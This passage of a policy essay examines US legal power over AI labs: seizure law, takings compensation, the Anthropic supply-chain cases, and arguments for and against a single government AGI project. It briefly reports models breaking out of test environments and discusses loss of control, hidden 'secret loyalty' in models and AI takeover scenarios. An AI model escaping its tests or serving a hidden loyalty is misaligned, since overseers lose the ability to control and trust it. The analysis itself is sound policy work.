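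Courts now rely less on Black's opinion than on a concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts into three groups by Congress's position on them. A president has the most power when Congress has authorized the act. When Congress has been silent, the president is in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the outcome depends heavily on circumstances. A president who defies Congress can win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot limit. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last group.

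If Congress passed a law for AI labs like the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, *Youngstown* would be unlikely to stop the president from seizing one, and the owners would mostly be disputing how much compensation they were owed. The Selective Service Act of 1948, which is still in force, gives the president a narrower power to take possession of a plant that refuses certain compulsory military orders. However, it covers only "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic program. A judge would have to read that wording very broadly to apply it to a chatbot company with millions of civilian users.

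Without such a law, a president would probably claim an emergency, such as the theft of a dangerous model. The government would have to explain why it couldn't wait for Congress, or why export controls and DPA orders wouldn't be enough. The lab's lawyers would argue that Congress had already addressed the question by giving presidents a requisition power in 1950 and letting it expire. That argument is decent but not conclusive, because letting a power lapse is weaker evidence of opposition than rejecting one outright, as Congress did in 1947. If Congress had voted down a takeover, or prescribed some other procedure for dangerous models, the president would almost certainly lose.

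Even if a court ruled against a president who had seized an AI lab, the government might keep the technology it wanted. The steel case took eight weeks, and the companies got their mills back in working order. Eight weeks is ample time for officials to copy a model's weights and study how the lab trained them, and a court could not undo what they had learned. To prevent this, a lab would need an emergency order within hours or days, before the government had a copy.

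### The price of a lab

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires the government to pay "just compensation," usually market value, when it takes private property for public use. Even a temporary takeover can require compensation. In 1951 the Supreme Court made the government pay a coal company for losses it had caused while running the company's mine during the war. The Court has also treated trade secrets as property, so a lab could probably demand payment even if officials took only a copy of its weights.

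Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, shows how the government might pay less by taking only a controlling stake in a company. If a company had 100 million shares worth $2 each, taking all of them would cost $200 million, but taking 51 percent, enough for control, would cost $102 million. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that Anthropic was seeking for its stock market listing in November 2026, a controlling 51 percent would cost about $714 billion, assuming each share carried one vote.

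Anthropic's securities filing describes two special shares that have no claim on the company's profits or assets. One lets a trust appoint most of the board, and the other gives the founders' company 50.1 percent of the votes. A government that took just those two shares would control Anthropic while leaving nearly all its economic value with the other shareholders. Porcaro doubts that the price would be zero, since control is worth something, but it might be far below $1.4 trillion. OpenAI has a related weakness, because a nonprofit with 26 percent of its stock appoints the entire board.

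The owners would have several objections:

- The president needed approval from Congress, as in *Youngstown*.
- A buyer who gets control should pay more than the ordinary share price.
- The government effectively took the other shareholders' property as well, by destroying its value.

Courts generally base compensation for a taking on what the owner lost, not what the government gained. This helps the government if the owner is a trust that could never have sold its share for a profit. Anthropic's other shareholders also have a weaker claim than usual, because the company is a public benefit corporation and has warned investors that the trust may act against their financial interests. Their claim gets stronger the more the government changes the business. An administration that seized a lab in an emergency would probably want to stop commercial sales or move the staff to military work, and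 a court would then be most likely to find that it had taken the whole company. The government is most likely to pay less if it runs the lab much as before, but then it has little reason to seize the lab.

### Restricting knowledge

The longest American attempt to control private research, apart from the atomic program's Restricted Data rules, concerned cryptography. The NSA dominated the field until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. The next year an NSA employee warned a professional society that publishing such work could violate arms export law, but researchers presented their papers anyway.

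The government then tried secrecy orders, which can block an inventor from disclosing the contents of a patent application. In 1978 it imposed one on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and withdrew it within months after his university protested. Secrecy orders would be even less useful against AI labs, which can keep their methods as trade secrets instead of patenting them.

Export controls on encryption lasted longer. The State Department classed strong encryption software as a munition, but after the programmer Phil Zimmermann released his program PGP in 1991, copies spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, which the export rules barely restricted.

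In 1993 the Clinton administration offered a technical compromise, the Clipper chip. It would encrypt telephone calls, and two government agencies would each hold part of a key that let police listen in with a warrant. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed in 1994 that users could keep the encryption and defeat the police access. Few people bought the devices, and the government abandoned the chip.

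Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the export rules in court after officials told him he needed a license to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge held that source code is speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional restraint on it. An appeals panel agreed 2–1 in 1999, but the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government loosened its rules in 2000 before any rehearing took place, so the case produced no binding appellate precedent.

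Control failed mainly because the methods were already public and short enough to print, and because businesses needed them. Unpublished model weights are easier to control because they are enormous files on a limited number of machines. The lab also wants to keep them secret, so it would struggle to claim a right to publish them. In January 2025, the Biden administration wrote a rule that would have required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. The Fable 5 order later used export law to restrict access to a running model.

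The ideas behind a model are more like cryptography, because an engineer can take a training technique to a new employer and an outside researcher can discover it independently. A law that made such techniques secret from their creation would stop some of this, but the government would face Bernstein's free speech argument if it tried to silence a professor who had never worked for a lab.

### Refusing to buy

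Anthropic publicly refused Hegseth's terms on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. He signed the formal designation on March 3. It rested on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court.

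The case in San Francisco concerned a law that lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems if "an adversary may sabotage" or subvert them. On August 27, Lin ruled against the government on nearly every claim. She held that the law deals with covert attacks, and that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. The Pentagon's only justification was a four-page memo, written after Hegseth's announcement, in which it warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. By the time of the ruling, the government no longer disputed that Anthropic has no access to models running on military systems. Hegseth had also failed to explain to Congress, as the law requires, which milder measures he had considered.

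Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by blacklisting it without notice or a chance to respond, and had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against it for its public criticism. Hegseth's post accused the company of "a master class in arrogance". His other conduct also made it hard to believe that he feared sabotage. Three days before the blacklisting, he had threatened to use the DPA, which would have meant treating Claude as essential to national security. The day after he signed the designation, his under secretary told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

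But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim, based on *Youngstown*, that Trump lacked any authority to order all agencies to drop its products. She found that Anthropic hadn't shown he clearly exceeded his constitutional powers, and she stressed that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI vendor it likes. *Youngstown* protects a company's property much better than its sales to the government.

Challenges under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The act's definition of a supply chain risk refers to sabotage or manipulation by "any person", while the older law refers to an adversary. On September 25, 2026, the court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions built into Claude had stopped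 it more than once from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed.

According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a trade group that backed Anthropic in court, the majority held that "manipulate" requires no bad motive and judged Anthropic by what it did to its product. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop deliberate subversion by deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a security risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

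The difference between "adversary" and "any person" explains much of the split over the statutes, but the courts also disagreed about the Constitution. Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. He found no due process violation because the company got prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterward.

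They also read the same incidents differently. The refusals Lin examined happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. She also noted that Anthropic had told the Pentagon it had no objection to the overseas operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, replies that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer, who filed a brief on the government's side, has a point about systems that soldiers depend on. But concern about reliability in combat can't explain why every civilian agency had to drop Claude, or why a contractor couldn't use it for unrelated work. The government conceded in San Francisco that no statute supported extending the ban to contractors' other business.

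Lin blocked the government-wide order and the contractor boycott, but the Washington ruling leaves in place the narrower exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain, including its contractors' work on those systems. Officials can therefore still make a lab choose between its restrictions and the defense market without invoking the DPA, which gives them considerable leverage over how the lab's models may be used.

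Both cases remained open in the fall. The government's appeal of Lin's March preliminary injunction was still pending in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its other case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The court had not ruled on that request by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. If Anthropic wins there, the Pentagon could still stop buying Claude, but would find it much harder to label a supplier a security risk for openly refusing its terms.

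## The argument for a single government AGI project, and the objections

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the US government will soon want far more from the labs than better contract terms. In Situational Awareness, his 2024 essay series, he predicts that a government AGI project, which he calls "The Project", will be under way by sometime between late 2026 and 2028. He also argues that the United States needs one, but he calls the prediction his main claim, and it could come true even if the project is a bad idea.

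### The forecast so far

Aschenbrenner expects a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and government, perhaps resembling Boeing's relationship with the Pentagon. He allows that the state could put AI researchers on the military payroll, but doesn't expect it to. The labs would merge more or less "voluntarily", Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. The trigger might be an AI that hacks critical systems on its own, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs. He compares the speed of the change to March 2020, when the country went from dismissing Covid to shutting down within weeks.

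By early December 2026 the leading labs were still competitors, and Congress had funded nothing like The Project. The closest thing to it was Trump's Super Intelligence Force, the task force that agreed the December audit deadlines with six companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). An intelligence chief in charge of AI policy fits the forecast well. But the force has no statutory authority (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it can't merge labs or take their computers.

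Aschenbrenner has been better at predicting what would alarm officials than how they would respond. Hacking ability did prompt the Fable 5 order, and models that broke out of test environments did lead to the White House accord, but these responses amounted to a short-lived export restriction and a voluntary pact. His forecast still has two years to run, and one bad shock could change a great deal. It is also rather loose. If a defense contract with a lab counts as a government project "in some form", the forecast has already come true. A merger of the leading labs or a trillion-dollar appropriation would be a fairer test.

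Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson doubt that a merger is inevitable. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), they accept that rising training costs will reduce the number of competitors. But if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make money. The government can also protect its interests through contracts and partnerships with several companies.

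In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This is more than Trump has delivered. Despite its name, the proposed program would work through multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies.

Critics disputed the commission's evidence that China was racing. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected within days, in *China hawks are manufacturing an AI arms race*. Two years later, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still find it far from clear that the two countries are racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that the US government has let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China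 under certain conditions. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, objects to nuclear analogies in general, which she thinks are misdirecting AI policy.

Some evidence points the other way. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) mentions that in 2025 the head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. That is one company's plan and doesn't show that the Chinese state is racing. A secret state program would leave little public evidence, but the possibility of one isn't enough reason to recommend starting a race.

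### Military power and theft

Aschenbrenner's case for The Project begins with military power. He expects superintelligence to make the entire US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war. In his view, the advantage would be so large that even nuclear powers could no longer deter whoever had superintelligence.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that an AGI project would give a country a decisive advantage over its rivals only under two conditions. The jump in ability would have to be sudden, because rivals could match or sabotage a gradual one. The AI would also have to stop nuclear retaliation, for example by finding every submarine and mobile launcher, or by building a missile defense that nothing gets through. Katzke also co-wrote the soft nationalization forecast.

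The political scientist James Fearon doubts that this is possible. He wrote one of the essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). By Rendall and colleagues' account, he argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Even brilliant designs must also be procured and manufactured before they can win a battle. Nobody can settle the question before the technology exists, and a cautious government would plan for the possibility. But the weaker claim that AI will be very important to the armed forces justifies only treating labs as the Pentagon treats other important suppliers.

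Aschenbrenner thinks the risk of theft alone justifies The Project. If stealing model weights became the top priority of China's intelligence service, a private company probably couldn't stop it without help from US intelligence agencies. He wants extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, less freedom for them to leave, and government protection for the data centers. Lab security did start out weak. RAND, a policy research organization, grades AI security from 1 to 5. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reported that no company then met level 3, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not a leading state.

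Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought agree that a single project would probably be harder to break into, because it would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them. But it would also be a more valuable target and so attract heavier and earlier attacks. They therefore expect centralization to help more against less capable thieves than against China. Katzke and Futerman add that putting everything in one place makes a military strike easier.

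The risk of theft is a good reason for the state to take charge of security at frontier labs, but it is a poor reason to merge them, mainly because the government could guard several labs at once. It could supply the security itself, or require it by law and make the companies pay. The United States has protected two competing nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, since 1952.

### Who would be in command

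Aschenbrenner compares a private lab owning superintelligence to Elon Musk commanding the nuclear arsenal. He thinks a chief executive in that position could overthrow the government, and he has little faith in the labs' own safeguards, which he says failed their first test. He argues that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have a much longer record of restraining power. He also wants the Senate to confirm the project's leaders and allied countries to take part as a further check.

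The objection is that The Project would combine the power of the state with that of the labs. Forethought points out that rival labs have the expertise to expose each other's misconduct, and that competition makes them sell good models to the public. A monopoly could keep its best models for itself. Outsiders would also find it harder to detect a secret loyalty, a model's hidden tendency to serve one person or group. A competing lab sells access to its models because it needs the money. A charter could require The Project to let many companies sell access to its models, but The Project's leaders could drop that rule once they were powerful enough.

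One of Aschenbrenner's footnotes weakens his argument. He remarks that a chief executive planning a coup wouldn't need employees to cooperate, because AI would already do most of their work. By the same logic, a president with an automated army wouldn't need officers to cooperate, yet their refusal is one of the checks he relies on. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the AI would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, and they doubt that a rushed, secret program would leave time to work out how. This doesn't make private control safe, but it does mean that moving superintelligence from a company to the government solves the problem only if the checks on government still work after automation.

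### Regulation as the alternative

Aschenbrenner accepts that regulation might work if AI progressed slowly. But he expects something closer to a war, with AI systems improving their successors so fast that the situation changes every week. He thinks a bureaucracy that spends years on standards could not keep up. In his example, officials with ambiguous safety results must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months, just as they learn from intelligence reports that China has stolen the weights.

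A government project would have trouble with such decisions too. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised the president. They first heard that China had started a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have crossed the AGI threshold and asked for government support. Participants had to judge whether such claims were true, and their advice depended heavily on how they defined AGI and whether they thought being first would bring a lasting advantage. Participants who expected a lasting advantage favored aggressive measures that would bypass normal procedures. Officials need their own technical experts to make these judgments, whether they run a lab or regulate it.

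Belfield describes how regulation could tighten in phases. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval before starting, as rocket launches do. Auditors would check data centers for hidden runs, for example by sending random chips a cryptographic challenge. A late response may mean that the chip is busy with unreported training. In the last phase, regulators could block a release until independent tests showed acceptable risks.

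Dario Amodei proposed legislation along similar lines in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The waiting period is the best answer to Aschenbrenner, because it slows the process he expects to move too fast for regulators. But it would bind only labs under US law, so the disadvantage it creates depends on how close behind foreign competitors are. Amodei's company, Anthropic, might also gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford, and the Trump adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture".

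The best safety argument for a single project is that it would end the race between Western labs. Forethought replies that regulation could also restrain the race, and that rival labs sometimes compete to look safer. The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling American computing power might lengthen the US lead and leave more time for a pause, but China might respond by merging its own labs or blockading Taiwan. Politicians who had justified the project as a race against China might also refuse to pause it.

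Hadshar and Davidson argue against centralization, mainly because it would concentrate power, but they stress their uncertainty. Their view depends partly on their estimate that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI is under 10 percent. Someone who thinks that risk is much higher and doesn't trust regulation to slow the labs has more reason to want a single project.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman suppose, as advocates of a race do, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. On those assumptions, they argue, a US race to build superintelligence would create three dangers.

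One objection is that the project could lead to war. A nuclear-armed rival would see it as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centers before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. The United States could avoid an attack if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, but then it would have no reason to race. It could try to hide the project, but enormous data centers are hard to hide. Or its rivals might hold off because they expected to win, in which case the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

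Another danger is that the owner could lose control of the AI, since an AI that can defeat every foreign army can also defeat its owner's army. The sudden jump in ability that would make it militarily decisive also leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling it, and a race draws money and people away from that work.

The third danger is domestic tyranny. Whoever controlled such a system would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies, and could use it to end the democracy that the project was meant to protect from China.

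The argument about war is the least certain of the three. Rendall and colleagues suspect that many leaders would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, though they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. The trap applies to anyone who races, whether a government or a company. A rival that feared American superintelligence would have a motive to bomb a private data center too, and a government might take over the labs to slow them down. But the commission explicitly asked for a race, and Aschenbrenner wants The Project partly to win one.

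Would countries race anyway, because neither trusts the other to stop? Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with these payoffs, shown here for one country:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

(Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which contradicts their explanation. The version here follows the explanation.)

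Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back then yields 10*p* on average, and racing yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when 10*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, which means *p* must be more than 1/9, or about 11 percent. With these numbers, a country needs very little trust in its rival to hold back, and even unreliable inspections could provide enough.

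The result depends on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, a country would hold back only if it thought its rival more than 50 percent likely to do the same. If it were more than 10, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race even though both would be better off if neither did. Katzke and Futerman chose a low number because they expect a lone winner to face war, loss of control or tyranny. The game therefore shows what follows from their argument but adds no evidence for it.

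Aschenbrenner would presumably choose a higher number. He thinks a healthy lead would let the United States spend some of its extra time on safety and then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China wouldn't strike first and that Washington would want to use its lead to work on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration is concerned about safety.

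### When racing pays

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose careful or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. The model does not assume a particular value for reaching AGI first. A careful country facing an accelerating one wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger.

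Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, a gain worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If that gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, joint caution is stable once each side trusts the other. For example, if coming first is worth 10 more than coming second and a careful country has a 20 percent chance of beating an accelerating rival, the gain is 3. Restraint then makes sense only if the harm from the shared danger is greater than 3.

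In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, a philosophy teacher calculates how likely disaster would have to be for a country to stop building if its rival also stopped. If disaster is exactly as bad as victory is good, the chance of disaster has to be above 50 percent. If disaster is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 percent. A reader objected that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure aging might value victory very highly, which would raise the threshold.

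Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and find that the temptation to race is strongest when two countries are evenly matched. In a winner-takes-all contest between equals, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply that a joint pause is stable once the harm from losing control is about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. A country would pause even while its rival raced only if the harm were more than about 8.9 times that value. Between these thresholds, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, so the outcome depends on trust. If winning brings a smaller advantage, the threshold for a joint pause falls.

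In the model, a lead makes the country ahead more willing to pause and the country behind less willing. For some parameter values, the leader stops while the other country keeps racing. This complicates Aschenbrenner's plan, because the lead that lets the United States slow down also gives China a reason to continue.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a pause more likely. They cite Biden's 2023 order, the international AI safety summit in Britain that year and the safety institutes that followed. That evidence is dated, since Trump has rescinded the order and now declares, in a line Rendall and colleagues quote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for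 cooperation. The models largely share the same logic, but people disagree about how much the winner would gain and how dangerous the race would be, and no formula can determine either.

A country can also prepare without deciding whether to race. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing defenses against AI-enabled weapons, however fast the technology advances. If such defenses worked, they would also shrink the winner's advantage, and in Roussel and colleagues' model a smaller advantage makes a joint pause easier to sustain.

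### International projects

Some writers would rather have several countries build AGI together. The mildest proposal is a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory founded in 1954. In most versions, member states would pool money, computers and researchers for open or safety-related research. CERN does no military work and publishes its results, but publishing would be a poor policy for models that could help an attacker. The laboratory wouldn't forbid anyone else from building AGI, so it might add another competitor. Governments might also hesitate to send their best researchers and scarce chips to a project whose results their rivals could use.

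Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) go much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposing a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other advanced AI development, still allow narrow AI, and share the benefits. This would end the race if every important country joined and obeyed. But the United States would have to stop its own companies' most valuable research, and China would have to trust a single facility whose AI might be able to defeat its army. The consortium would also concentrate power more than any national project could.

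MacAskill and Hadshar (2025) suggest a more attractive arrangement in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. Intelsat, a US-led organization founded in 1964, owned a global system of communications satellites. Member countries contributed capital and voted according to their shares, and the United States started with a majority. An AGI version would pool allies' money and expertise and give them a say and a share of the returns, while the United States kept the largest role. Intelsat placed few restrictions on its members, mainly requiring them to consult it before setting up competing systems. American AI companies might refuse to share their profits, and allies might refuse to pay for a project in which they could never outvote the United States. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat for decades and set up its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971.

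Belfield proposes an allied partnership that would begin with a pilot, expand if the pilot worked, absorb the remaining projects and then seek agreements with adversaries. Under this plan, only countries with certified AI regulation could import the most advanced chips. Aschenbrenner also wants an alliance of democracies, which would offer other countries the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they agreed not to build their own. To take that offer, China would have to accept an American lead in a technology that Aschenbrenner expects to overturn the military balance.

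The United States and the Soviet Union failed to reach a similar bargain in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled dangerous atomic work, but the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Countries negotiating over AI would face the same dispute over who gives up an advantage first, and would also have to agree on inspections. For now, inspectors could rely on huge data centers being easy to spot, but Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run.
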